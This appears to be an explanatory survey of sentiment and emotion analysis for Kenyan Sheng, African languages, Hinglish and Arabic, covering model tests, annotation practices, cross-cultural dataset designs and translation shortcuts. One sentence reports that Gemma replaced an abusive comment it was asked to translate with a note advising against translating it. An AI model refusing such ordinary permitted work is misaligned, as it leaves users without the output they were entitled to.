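Sheng is a slang that mixes Swahili, English and other Kenyan languages. It began in the poorer eastern neighbourhoods of Nairobi and, according to *RideKE* (2025), has since spread across age groups and social classes. *Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested models on messages from two WhatsApp groups in which young people with HIV talked with one another and with a medical facilitator. The messages mix English, Swahili and Sheng. One aim was to flag negative messages for the facilitator.

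The team kept 3,719 messages of three or more words and asked seven models to label each one and explain why. Three were OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of GPT-4), and four were open models: Google's Gemma-7b, Meta's Llama-2-70b, and Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7b and Mistral-7b. Mistral-7b had the highest weighted F1, just ahead of GPT-4.

That ranking means very little, because 94% of the messages were neutral. A program that labelled everything neutral would get a weighted F1 of about 0.91 and never alert the facilitator. Mistral-7b did best on neutral messages, while GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo were better at finding the 137 negative ones. Of the messages entirely in Swahili, 11% were negative, compared with 2% of those entirely in English, so a model that relies on the English words will tend to miss complaints.

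One of the researchers, who speaks all three languages, then read the models' explanations for 261 messages. Models often gave the right label but a wrong explanation. All seven correctly labelled "Hi guys meeting yetu imekuewaje" as neutral, but only GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo identified it as a question about how the meeting went. Llama-2 interpreted the last word as "it's okay", and Mixtral interpreted it as saying that someone had organised the meeting.

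"Kama hauko shule shindaapo" means "If you are not in school, stay there", a put-down telling someone without schooling to keep out of the discussion. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo translated it correctly but labelled it neutral, as if it were practical advice. Llama-2 correctly labelled it negative, but only because it misread the message as sad news about a school closing.

Some errors involved neither Swahili nor slang. All seven models labelled an English chain message beginning "Send to everyone you love" as positive, while the human label was neutral.

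### Rewriting messages to reverse their sentiment

In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), a second study of these groups, two Kenyans in their early twenties labelled 6,197 messages. They agreed on all but 76, after practising together and meeting regularly to discuss hard cases. About 19% of the messages they agreed on were labelled positive, compared with 2% in the first study. The second study kept very short messages such as "Hahaha", which may account for much of the increase, but the annotators may also have used a different standard. Scores from the two studies therefore can't be compared.

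To test whether models would notice a change of sentiment, the team had GPT-4 rewrite each of the 1,547 positive and negative messages in three ways that reversed its sentiment, then choose the best version. For example, "Napenda wazo lako" (I like your idea) became "Sipendi wazo lako" (I dislike your idea). The table shows the average F1 for the positive and negative classes before and after the rewriting, and the percentage of rewritten messages for which each model returned a label.

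| Model | F1, original | F1, rewritten (labelled messages only) | Rewritten messages labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.96 | 0.98 | 100% |
| GPT-4-32k | 0.97 | 0.98 | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 99.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.94 | 0.98 | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.98 | 47.6% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 47.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.87 | 0.93 | 37.6% |

Ochieng and colleagues multiplied F1 by the share of messages labelled, which gave Gemma a score of 0.47, and concluded that open models are fragile when sentiment changes. But Gemma was nearly always right when it answered. Three models from different developers each labelled only about 47.5% of the messages, which looks more like a technical fault than a shared difficulty with the same messages. Only Phi-4 clearly misread the altered messages, mostly those meant to have become positive, yet it reported the highest confidence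 of any model, 4.7 out of 5.

The scores for the two GPT-4 models are probably too high. In a sample of 50 rewrites, human raters found the change of sentiment clear in only 79% and natural-sounding in 68%. If people can't tell that a message has become negative, a model that labels it negative is matching the sentiment GPT-4 was meant to produce rather than a human reading. GPT-4 also tended to remove the features that make the originals difficult, replacing slang and mixed language with standard Swahili or English. In one case it turned a complaint about a cough, half in Swahili, into a cheerful message entirely in English.

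Two annotators also scored 480 of the models' explanations, giving each a 0 or 1 for whether it was faithful to the message, appropriate to the culture, logical, and clear and complete. The GPT-4 models got nearly perfect marks. Mistral-7B's explanations ranked last, although it had tied for the best F1 (0.90) on the messages the annotators agreed about. GPT-4 also scored the explanations and generally gave higher marks than the human raters. A bad explanation could mislead a facilitator who relies on it to understand a message, even though an explanation doesn't prove how a model reached its label.

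### How slang, insults and spelling mislead models

Slang can reverse a word's usual polarity. In standard Swahili, *kutesa* means to torment. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (Oketch, 2025) gives the example of *dawa za kutesa*, a Sheng expression for serious or powerful medicine. A program that looks words up in a list would count the phrase as negative, and so might a model whose training data contained *kutesa* mostly in news about violence.

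Insults can be friendly within a group. "You're a fool" can be banter between African American friends, though Dorn and colleagues note that white readers may take it as an insult. A model that has mostly seen an insult in angry messages will tend to find anger in it even among friends. Dorn and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly different features of African American English were associated with each emotion label. The N-word had an average effect of 0.17 on the African American annotators' labels, 0.20 on the models' and 0.29 on the outsiders'. The models therefore relied on it only slightly more than the African American annotators did, so profanity probably doesn't fully explain why the models find anger where there is none.

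Code-mixing can occur inside a single word. One young person in Nairobi wrote "wananiboo" ("they are boring me"), which adds Swahili prefixes for "they", the present tense and "me" to the English "bore". A model that can process both languages could still fail to recognize "bore" in it. In Indian English, code-mixing can make a joke harder to detect. Mistral misclassified "Bridge chori ho jaaega" ("the bridge will get stolen"), which is Hindi except for the first word.

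*Small Wins Big* (2026) tested models on sarcasm in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and every model did worse on it than on English. Fine-tuning one model on English sarcasm gave 64% accuracy on Hinglish sarcasm, while fine-tuning it on Hinglish sentiment gave 59%. For that model, training on the same task in a different language worked better than training on a different task in the same language.

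Irregular spelling can also turn one word into another. One message from a Nairobi HIV support group reads "it was heard to take drugs bt i just take heart". The writer means that taking their medicine was hard but they are staying strong. A model has to interpret "heard" as "hard" and use the context to interpret "drugs" as medicine. In the first Nairobi study, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo handled misspellings and abbreviations well, but the other models often didn't, especially outside English.

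### What better models have and haven't fixed

Larger models make fewer outright translation errors, and newer small ones read plain sentiment well across varieties of English. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on BESSTIE. All three scored 85 to 87 on sentiment but only 34 to 38 on sarcasm. The sarcasm figures are probably not macro-F1, since always answering "not sarcastic" would score above 40 on that measure, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier scores. Still, sarcasm is clearly much harder for these models than sentiment.

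Systems also still struggle with unstated attitudes. GPT-4 interpreted every word of the message about school correctly but missed the contempt. The gap between varieties can also persist as errors become rarer. GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger about a third as often as SpanEmo, but its errors fell at least as disproportionately on African American English. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better on both problems.

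Training models on more text in the neglected varieties doesn't reliably solve the problem. Painter and colleagues trained their three models further on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing in 18 varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican. Qwen's sarcasm score rose from 38 to 43, but Llama's fell from 38 to 35 and Gemma's from 34 to 13. Gemma's score recovered to 26 after the team retrained it to follow instructions, so it had probably become worse at following them rather than at reading English.

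## How is sentiment data collected from native speakers?

Native speakers had already labelled the test texts, so Painter and colleagues could tell that extra training had made Gemma worse at sarcasm. Most languages have no such labels. To create them, a team has to find texts, check which language they are in, recruit annotators and settle their disagreements, and each step affects what the finished labels mean.

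Muhammad and colleagues did all of this for AfriSenti, a collection of tweets in 14 African languages. They made ten of the datasets themselves. The other four (Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin) come from the earlier *NaijaSenti* (Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues, 2022).

### Finding the tweets

Twitter's own filter helped only with Amharic, so the team started with the names of countries where most speakers of a language live. Ethiopia produced so few Oromo tweets that the team searched for Oromo worldwide. Where a place had several languages, the team added stopwords, which are common words like "the" and "of" in English. Few African languages have such lists, so the team counted words in news and religious texts, removed those typical of only one kind of text (such as "God"), and kept about 50 that were common across the different kinds. Native speakers checked the lists. For Algerian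 Arabic, native speakers also suggested search words, including city names and the word for "the crowd".

Searching by stopword can also return tweets in the wrong language. In NaijaSenti, a search for the Igbo word *nke* also returned Hausa tweets, so the team limited its searches to within 25 miles of places where most people speak the target language. The team also collected tweets from news accounts to get neutral examples, but conversations involving BBC Hausa made up 54% of the data collected through Hausa accounts. A model trained on such a sample might learn patterns specific to conversations with the BBC.

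The team then removed tweets in the wrong language. Searches for Amharic words had returned Tigrinya tweets, and searches for Algerian words had returned Tunisian and Moroccan tweets. Software could identify Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. For Twi and Xitsonga, native speakers sorted 2,000 tweets by hand, and the team trained a model on these to help sort the rest. The team kept tweets that mixed languages, which seems right, since about 43% of the Igbo tweets in NaijaSenti also contain English.

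### From three opinions to one label

NaijaSenti had three annotators and a coordinator for each language, all with a background in computer science or linguistics. They practised in three rounds of 100 tweets. Agreement was poor in the first two, so the team switched to a simpler questionnaire. The annotators then worked through batches of 1,000 tweets and met to discuss any tweets that all three had labelled differently.

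The team distinguished partial disagreement, such as positive against neutral, from total disagreement, which means positive against negative.

| The three labels | What happens |
|---|---|
| Positive, positive, positive | The tweet is positive |
| Positive, positive, neutral | The tweet is positive |
| Positive, positive, negative | Someone else reviews the tweet and decides |
| Positive, neutral, negative | The team discards the tweet |

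A simple majority vote would label the third tweet positive. NaijaSenti's rule reflects the fact that mistaking an insult for praise is a worse error than mistaking it for a plain statement. The drawback is that the final label for the most disputed tweets kept in the dataset depends on who reviews them.

AfriSenti chose labels by majority vote in most languages, but for Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo, two people labelled each tweet and a more experienced third person chose the final label. When the Algerian annotators disagreed over sarcasm, two more people labelled the tweet, and the team dropped it if there was still no agreement. The team also removed offensive Algerian tweets to protect the annotators, so the Algerian test data contains less anger than Algerian Twitter does.

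Discarding tweets also makes the agreement figures look better. NaijaSenti's annotators could originally choose "mixed" or "indeterminate" as well as the usual three labels, and in most of the languages they agreed least on "mixed". When the team reduced the five labels to three, kappa for Pidgin rose from 0.35 to 0.46, but the number of tweets fell from 29,837 to 17,243. Some of the improvement must come from leaving out difficult tweets.

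### Why some annotators agreed more than others

The table shows AfriSenti's free-marginal kappa for each language, with the difficulties that Muhammad and colleagues reported. Swahili has no figure.

| Language | Kappa | Reported difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.66 | Tone rarely written |
| Yorùbá | 0.65 | Tone rarely written |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.62 | – |
| Igbo | 0.61 | Tone rarely written |
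| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.60 | – |
| Twi | 0.51 | Letters missing from keyboards, playful insults |
| Tigrinya | 0.51 | Few annotators, poor internet access |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 0.50 | Sarcasm, mixed languages |
| Xitsonga | 0.50 | Sarcasm, mixed languages, two variants |
| Amharic | 0.47 | – |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.43 | – |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.41 | Sarcasm |
| Oromo | 0.20 | Few annotators, poor internet access |

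When tone isn't written, words like Igbo *akwa* are ambiguous. Writing also loses intonation, so nearly the same Igbo words can praise someone's maturity or ask whether they will ever talk sense. But all three languages with this problem are among the four with the highest agreement between annotators, so it can't be a major cause of low agreement in general. Most tweets probably contain enough other clues to show their sentiment.

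Sarcasm and mixed languages fit the figures better. Mozambicans mix several languages in their tweets, and some of the annotators didn't know all of them. The difficulty in Twi was that insults change meaning. *Tweaa* used to be offensive and is now mostly playful, and young people say *gyae gyimii*, literally "stop fooling", when they just mean "stop".

Oromo's kappa of 0.20 is low enough to make the labels hard to use. With three possible labels, it means that the two annotators agreed on about 47% of tweets (0.20 × 0.67 + 0.33), compared with 33% if they had guessed. The same calculation gives 77% for Hausa. The team found severe problems in the Oromo annotators' work even after training them, and it had trouble finding annotators with computers and reliable internet access. But it reports the same practical problems for Tigrinya, where kappa was 0.51, so something else must also have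 lowered agreement for Oromo.

The team had too few Oromo and Tigrinya tweets to train a model, so it tested models trained on the other languages. The best one, trained on Hausa, matched the gold label for 69% of Tigrinya tweets but only 47% of Oromo ones. Since the Oromo annotators agreed with each other about as rarely, the model's low score may reflect inconsistent labels more than poor knowledge of Oromo.

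### What matching pretraining added

Teams can also collect unlabelled text in a language. It costs less than labelled text, and developers can use it to continue a model's pretraining before fine-tuning. In the 2023 AfriSenti experiments, XLM-R-large, the larger version of XLM-RoBERTa, classified 55.7% of Kinyarwanda tweets correctly after fine-tuning. AfroXLMR-large, the same model with further pretraining on African languages, classified 70.6% correctly. Size alone hadn't helped, since a smaller version of XLM-R had scored 56.7%.

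Of the 12 languages tested, Kinyarwanda had the largest gain from using AfroXLMR-large instead of XLM-R. AfroXLMR-large was pretrained on Kinyarwanda, Yorùbá, Igbo and Pidgin, and XLM-R was not. The gain averaged about 8 points across these four languages, though it was only 1.5 points in Pidgin. It averaged 2 points across the five languages that both models were pretrained on, with no gain in Amharic. Twi gained 4 points although neither model was pretrained on it, so some of the benefit seems to carry over from other languages.

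The kind of text used in pretraining also matters. XLM-T, which is the smaller XLM-R pretrained further on tweets, raised accuracy in Moroccan Arabic from 50.9% to 58.3%. It also had the best result of any model in Algerian Arabic, ahead of the much larger AfroXLMR-large.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *AfroXLMR-Social*, Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) continued AfroXLMR's pretraining with about 3.6 million unlabelled sentences from X and the news. This raised its macro-F1 on AfriSenti from 71.0 to 72.7 for Kinyarwanda, and from 51.4 to 58.2 on average over the 14 languages. About a third of the average gain comes from Swahili, where the score rose from 28.3 to 61.4. The 28.3 looks like the result of a failed training run, since AfroXLMR-large had reached 63% accuracy on Swahili two years earlier. Without Swahili, the average gain is 4.8 points.

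Belay and colleagues also list GPT-4o's score on the Kinyarwanda tweets as 71.6, so by 2025 a prompted model was close to the best fine-tuned one in that language. *AfroBench* (2023) found that prompted models did worse than fine-tuned ones across African-language tasks, but GPT-5 has since outperformed the fine-tuned models on Setswana sentiment.

Developers now continue the pretraining of large generative models in the same way. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) did so with text in 20 African languages, later extended to 50. Training a version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters took about nine hours on 16 GPUs, so text is scarcer than computing power.

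### Does it matter when annotators work?

In the Setswana project, three students who were native speakers labelled 3,565 tweets. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 overall but fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The project recorded the time of every label, and *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* compares the tweets by how much time passed between the first and last annotator's label.

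| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The students' university calendar may explain some of this. The sharpest drop in agreement came in a batch that coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and in the last batch the students' labels for the same tweet were on average more than 20 days apart. Two of the three also gave longer runs of the same label as the project went on, which suggests they were paying less attention. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but speed didn't predict agreement.

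The study recommends that all annotators finish each batch within 48 hours or, better, label the same tweets together in an online session. The 48-hour limit is easy to adopt and probably worth trying. The online session is riskier. A kappa of 0.98 is suspiciously high for sentiment, given that trained annotators in Nigeria reached about 0.6. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but people who label the same tweet within a minute may well be sitting together and talking. If so, their labels weren't independent, which would explain the high agreement.

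The effect of timing is also hard to separate from that of fatigue. In the first two batches, the three labels for a tweet were on average less than a day apart, so many of the tweets labelled close together must have been labelled while the students were still fresh. To separate the two effects, a team could randomly assign tweets to be labelled either within an hour or a week apart, by people in different places, and then have a new group of native speakers relabel a sample of both. If labelling at the same time improves quality, the new group should agree more often with the labels given within an hour.

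Whatever the explanation, teams can also report kappa for every batch, watch for long runs of one label, and include a few previously labeled tweets in each new batch to see whether annotators still label them the same way.

### Local reviewers in India, Kenya and Nigeria

AfriSenti provides no way to measure how much searching for emotional words skewed its sample. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) built a comparison into their dataset. They collected 9,600 YouTube comments, 3,200 each from popular channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Annotators decided whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether it treated gender positively, negatively or neutrally.

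The search words came from earlier datasets and from the chatbot Grok 4. Three reviewers per country then checked whether people there used each term, corrected translations and added missing slang. Only 776 of the 1,530 entries in the final lists appeared in the comments. For Kenya, it was 137 of 366, even though the team had 85 million Kenyan comments. The reviewers may have been thinking of terms used in speech or on other platforms, or they may have been reluctant to reject Grok's suggestions.

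For each country, the team took 1,500 comments containing a search word, 1,500 chosen at random and 200 containing no search word. Of the gender-related comments with an agreed attitude, 18% were negative in the random sample, compared with 46% in the whole dataset. Treating the whole dataset as typical of how Indians, Kenyans and Nigerians discuss gender would therefore greatly overestimate the hostility. The random sample yields fewer relevant comments, because only about 30% of it concerns gender, but it is the only part that can show what people usually write.

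Annotators' agreement about the attitude, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.49 in Nigeria. Of the 362 gender-related comments on which no two annotators chose the same attitude, 306 were from Nigeria. Koch and colleagues attribute such cases to phrases that can be read as description, praise or stereotype, such as "big boy", "man must hustle" and the Igbo *nwanyi oma* ("good woman").

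The annotators' languages may have contributed. The three Nigerians reported knowing English, Hausa and Yorùbá, but 7% of the Nigerian comments contain Igbo and 18% contain Pidgin. They could use translation tools, but these are least reliable for slang. The Indian annotators reported knowing English, Hindi and Bengali, with some knowledge of other Indian languages, and 11% of the Indian comments contain Tamil. They still agreed well, so gaps in the annotators' language knowledge are at most part of the explanation. The Nigerian case shows that recruiting "native speakers from Nigeria" is too vague a plan for a country with more than 500 languages.

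The labels from one country were of limited use in another. A small model trained on comments from all three countries scored 0.67 (macro-F1) at identifying the attitude, but the average fell to 0.47 when the model was tested on a country left out of its training data. Having fewer examples didn't cause the drop, since a model trained on one country alone did about as well on that country as one trained on all three. With a few thousand local labels, the small model did at least as well on this task as GPT-5.4, a much larger model. When prompted, GPT-5.4 scored 0.64 on the whole dataset and 0.53 on the random comments, where the small model scored 0.64.

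### Annotators who have lived in both cultures

Researchers can also address cultural bias by hiring annotators who know more than one culture. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Bias Matters*, labelled metaphors and sentiment in 4,397 Chinese and 4,064 English advertisements with pictures. The five Chinese annotators had all lived in Western countries for over two years, two for over six. The three English-speaking annotators had spent more than two years in China or elsewhere in the East. The annotators could report suspected cultural bias to the team as they worked.

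Native speakers who have lived abroad for years are less likely to miss a foreign meaning. In English, for example, calling someone a dinosaur means they are old-fashioned, but in Chinese it means they are ugly. The annotators also agreed well about sentiment, with a kappa of 0.82. But people who have been away that long may no longer read an advertisement as their neighbours at home would, so they are a good choice for explaining a text to outsiders but a poor one for estimating how a typical viewer in Chengdu reacts to it.

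Among advertisements with metaphors, annotators labelled 75% of the English ones and 56% of the Chinese ones as positive. This 19-point gap is weak evidence of a cultural difference, because each group labelled only advertisements in its own language, and the advertisements came from different sources. The Chinese team had searched the web for topics that included smoking, bullying and anger. Since both groups knew both cultures, Yang and colleagues could have asked each to label a few hundred of the other's advertisements to measure how much of the gap came from differences in how the groups judged them.

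### Three designs and what each can show

NaijaSenti has the same problem on a larger scale. In its three-label version, 55% of the Pidgin tweets are negative, compared with only 17% of the Yorùbá tweets. This difference could come from the speakers, the searches used to find the tweets, or the annotators, because the two sets share no tweets or annotators.

Other teams show every group the same material. For CuLEmo, people in six countries labelled the same 400 events. *ArtELingo* (Mohamed, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for translation by using paintings. English, Chinese and Arabic speakers looked at the same paintings, chose one of nine emotion labels for each and explained their choice in their own language. Most of the roughly 80,000 paintings have at least five responses per language.

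| | Local texts labelled locally | Same scenarios in each country | Same images in each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AfriSenti | CuLEmo | ArtELingo |
| What stays the same | Only the set of labels | The event described | The picture |
| What it can show | How well a system reads what people there write | Whether people expect to feel differently about an event | Whether people feel differently about what they see, and why |
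| Main weakness | Texts and readers differ together | Translations may differ, and some events are foreign | Nobody reads a message |

ArtELingo's main advantage is that annotators explain in writing why they chose an emotion. For a black-and-white picture of bare trees, an English speaker and a Chinese speaker chose sadness and wrote about dead trees, while an Arabic speaker chose contentment and praised the detail. The labels alone wouldn't show that the Arabic speaker was judging the drawing and the other two were judging the scene.

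Comparisons may be unfair even when every group sees the same pictures, because most of the paintings are Western. Chinese and Arab artists together account for only about 1% of the source collection. Chen and colleagues added 1,864 works from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indian and Islamic traditions when they built ArtECulture from this data. They also found that fewer than half of ArtELingo's pictures had a majority emotion among English speakers, and likewise among Arabic speakers. Five viewers are often too few to establish how a culture sees a painting, and a culture may not have a single view.

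The annotator groups differed in how they were recruited as well as in culture. The English responses came from an earlier project with participants in the US, the UK, New Zealand, Australia and Canada, according to KAUST (2022). Mohamed and colleagues found Arabic speakers through universities in the Middle East, whose students recruited their families, and Chinese speakers through the technology company Baidu. A model could predict the chosen emotion from the written explanation 93% of the time in Chinese, but 66% in English and 56% in Arabic. Chinese speakers may express emotion more clearly in writing, but it seems at least as likely that Baidu's recruits had learned to name the emotion in their explanations.

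A company that wants to sort Hausa complaints needs local texts labelled by local people, because none of the other designs tests that task. A researcher who wants to know whether cultures differ needs material shared across them. A team with money for both could collect local texts in each country and have annotators label a few hundred texts from the other countries too.

### What a team should write down

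Later users can't judge the labels unless the team records how it made them. The record should first describe the annotators, including their age, every language they read and where they have lived, because "native speaker" can describe people as different as students in Pretoria, Egyptian families and Chinese experts who have spent six years in the West.

Anyone using the labels also needs to know what the annotators saw. Koch and colleagues showed them only the text of each comment, without the video's title or the surrounding comments. Knowing what the video was about might have settled a dispute over whether "big boy" was praise or mockery.

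The instructions given to annotators can decide the label by themselves. The Setswana guidelines treated factual statements about bad events as neutral, while NaijaSenti's treated failure as negative, so "I failed my exam" could be neutral in one dataset and negative in the other. GENDIS labels a Nigerian comment negative even though it gives a film ten out of ten. Its annotators were judging attitudes to gender and counted any restrictive idea of manhood as negative, including the writer's remark "almost cried but hard man no dey cry". A model trained on this label as ordinary sentiment would learn that the writer disliked the film.

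Pay should be recorded too, since it affects who applies and how much time they can give each text. The AfriSenti paper thanks volunteers, and the Setswana students received their university's standard hourly rate. Koch and colleagues give exact daily rates, worth about $4.40 in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10 to $14 in Kenya. Each annotator labelled 3,200 comments in 10 to 12 hours, or one every 11 to 14 seconds. If a paid day lasted eight hours, the Indian annotators earned about $6 each for the whole job.

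## Can translation or machine-made labels replace native speakers?

Recruiting and training annotators for every language is slow, so researchers often look for ways to do without them. The table lists three shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What it saves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Translate each text into English, then classify it | Labelled data and tools in the original language | The feeling survives translation |
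| Translate English training data or word lists into the target language | Labelling in the target language | The English label still fits, and the translation resembles what people write |
| Have a large language model label the texts | Human annotators | The model reads the texts as native speakers would |

### Arabic posts read in English

Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko (2015), in *How Translation Alters Sentiment*, tested translation in both directions, starting with 1,199 online posts in Levantine Arabic. At least ten Arabic speakers labelled the sentiment of each post, and the majority label became the standard. The posts came with human English translations, and the team added machine translations. English speakers labelled both. The team also trained a separate program on each version of the posts, always with the Arabic speakers' labels, and tested it on posts it hadn't seen.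 The table shows the percentage of labels that matched those of the Arabic speakers.

| | Original Arabic | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | – | 71 | 57 |
| Program | 65 | 68 | 62 |

Always answering "negative" would have scored 48%. On average, 74% of the Arabic annotators chose the majority label, so translation's score of 71% looks like a small loss. This comparison makes translation look slightly better than it is, because a second panel of ten Arabic speakers would probably have matched the first panel more often than a single annotator did.

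The program did better than English speakers on the machine translations because many of the translation errors were consistent. For example, the translation system turned a phrase meaning "Oh God grant victory to" into "God forsake". English speakers read this as negative, but the program had learned from the Arabic labels that posts containing it were positive. In this experiment, translation replaced Arabic language tools but not Arabic annotators. An English classifier with no Arabic labels to learn from might well have scored below 62%.

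Translation also made posts seem more neutral. Arabic speakers labelled 11% of the originals neutral, while English speakers labelled 22% of the human translations and 27% of the machine translations neutral. A bilingual judge examined 100 disagreements between the two groups for each type of translation, and attributed 95 of those over machine translations to bad translation, but only 41 of those over human translations. Cultural differences were a more common reason for the human translations (73 posts, some with both reasons). For example, "honestly... I have no comment" looks neutral in English, but Arabic speakers often use the original as a criticism. These figures are one person's opinion about posts that the program had classified correctly, so they may not hold for disagreements in general. They still suggest that better translation would fix many errors, but not all.

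### How well do newer systems preserve feelings?

Machine translation has improved greatly since 2015. In *Lost without translation*, Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) collected 247 phrases in 11 languages used in India, describing depression, a normal mood or one of two kinds of mania. They converted each phrase into a list of numbers and had an algorithm sort the phrases into four groups. With the original scripts and a model built for Indian languages, the groups matched the moods for 31% of the phrases, about what guessing would achieve. When Gemini 2.5 Pro first translated the phrases into English, the figure was 80%, and when bilingual psychiatrists translated them, it was 81%.

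The experiment by Shivaprakash and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that current models can't represent moods directly from Indian languages. An algorithm that has to sort phrases in 11 languages into four groups may sort them by language instead of mood, and translating everything into English removes that possibility. Sorting only the 73 Bengali phrases would have been a fairer test. Gemini must have captured the meaning of the originals to translate them so well, but the team didn't ask it to name the moods directly. The result is better evidence that good machine translation can now be nearly as useful as an expert's, at least for short statements of mood. Most of the phrases came from mental health professionals describing how patients answer, so real patients may be harder to understand.

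Finer emotion categories lose more in translation. In *Beyond Semantics*, Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026) had three small language models translate 7,386 English Reddit comments into five European languages and back. Macro-F1 for emotion classification fell by only 3 to 5 points on average. But even with the best combination of model, prompt and classifier, F1 for anger fell by almost 10 points, from 57 to 47. In the worst cases, F1 fell by 22 points for desire and 17 for fear.

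Some errors were simple. *Sad* means "orchard" in Polish, and "Sad RIP" was translated as "Garden RIP". Gemma replaced one abusive comment with a note advising against translating it, which removed the anger. Asking the models to preserve emotion, tone and intensity made almost no difference on average.

A single translation might lose less than a round trip. But all the comments were originally written in English, so the experiment couldn't measure the loss of Polish ways of expressing anger that have no English equivalent.

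Translation can also hide differences between languages. In *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025) found that both human and machine translators shift a text's emotional vocabulary towards what is usual in the target language. A researcher who translated Japanese and Brazilian posts into English to compare how emotional they were would therefore probably underestimate the difference.

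### Translating the training data

Mohammad and colleagues also translated 9,912 labelled English tweets into Arabic and added them to the Arabic training posts. Accuracy fell from 62% to 43%, worse than always answering "negative". A far larger share of the English tweets were neutral, but sampling them to match the Arabic posts' mix of labels helped only a little. The main problem was probably that Google Translate's Arabic at the time was too different from the dialect people wrote online. A current system might reduce accuracy much less, though it would still have to produce the right dialect.

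A fluent translation can still carry the wrong label. De Bruyne (2023), in *The Paradox of Multilingual Emotion Detection*, criticises XED, a dataset in 32 languages whose creators labelled English subtitles and copied the labels to their translations. Copying labels this way assumes that a line has the same emotional effect in every language. De Bruyne also criticises XLM-EMO, a model for 19 languages, partly because its French and German training data were machine translations from Spanish. The paradox in the title is that adding languages this way seems inclusive but treats all their speakers as if they used the same emotion categories.

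De Bruyne recommends texts written and labelled by native speakers, with emotion words from their own language. Ratings of valence and arousal would then make the languages comparable. The paper presents an argument, with no experiment, and it relies on constructionist psychology, which basic-emotion theorists reject. But its objection to translated test data holds under either theory, since a high score on translated French doesn't show that a system can recognise emotion in what French people write. Some researchers now avoid translated data. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) left out XLM-EMO's French and German texts because they were translations, and a French dataset because a language model had generated it.

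Translating the text before anyone labels it avoids the problem of copied labels. Belay and colleagues did this for CuLEmo, and native speakers corrected details of the machine translations, such as grammatical gender in Amharic.

A cheaper compromise is to copy the English labels and have native speakers correct them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) did this for a different task, labelling how chatbots respond to users' factual errors, and the native speakers sometimes changed the labels. The two speakers of each language agreed well (kappas of at least 0.80), but they started from the same copied labels, which probably raised their agreement.

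### Translating word lists

Translated word lists worked better than translated tweets in the Arabic experiment. Adding the best one raised the program's accuracy from 62.0% to 63.5%. When a native speaker checked 300 of its entries, 88% had the same sentiment in Arabic as in English. The other entries can fail in several ways:

- **A missing concept.** Russian *toska* is a spiritual anguish with no particular cause. English has no word for it, so a list translated from English is unlikely to include it.
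- **A shifted meaning.** The usual translation of "anger" may be closer to envy in some languages of the Caucasus.
- **A changed strength.** In Wiśniewski and Czudy's experiment, one comment came back from Polish as "He's bothering you" with one prompt and "You're being tormented" with another. If a list scored "bother" at −1 and "torment" at −4 (invented figures), the translator's choice would make the comment seem four times as negative.

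A translated list can also miss many of the words in a text. The Romanian version of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a word-counting program popular with psychologists, has 47,825 entries, about seven times as many as the English one. Yet it recognises only 67% of the words in a text, compared with 87% in English (Kučera and Mehl, 2022). *Beyond English*, the paper that discusses these figures, reports that translating the text into English and using the original list gives better results than translating the list. The evidence it cites includes Dutch, German and Spanish, which are all close to English and have plenty of data for training translation systems.

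### How closely do model labels match native ones?

In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) compared labels from three GPT models with human labels in 12 languages. Their African data came from AfriSenti. The table shows F1 for positive, negative and neutral tweets in six of the languages, using the best GPT model for each. The last column gives the best score for a model trained on human labels, as reported in the study that released each dataset.

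| Language | Best GPT model | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| English | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Amharic | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Hausa | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Igbo | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Xitsonga | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The trained models for Arabic and English date from 2017, so GPT was compared with weaker models in those languages. Over all eight African languages, GPT averaged 0.60 and the trained models 0.72. Inconsistent human labels can't explain GPT's low score in Igbo, because a small model learned to predict those labels much more accurately. GPT-4 labelled neutral tweets in English and Arabic as positive or negative more often than the older GPT-3.5 did, so a newer model doesn't always match people better.

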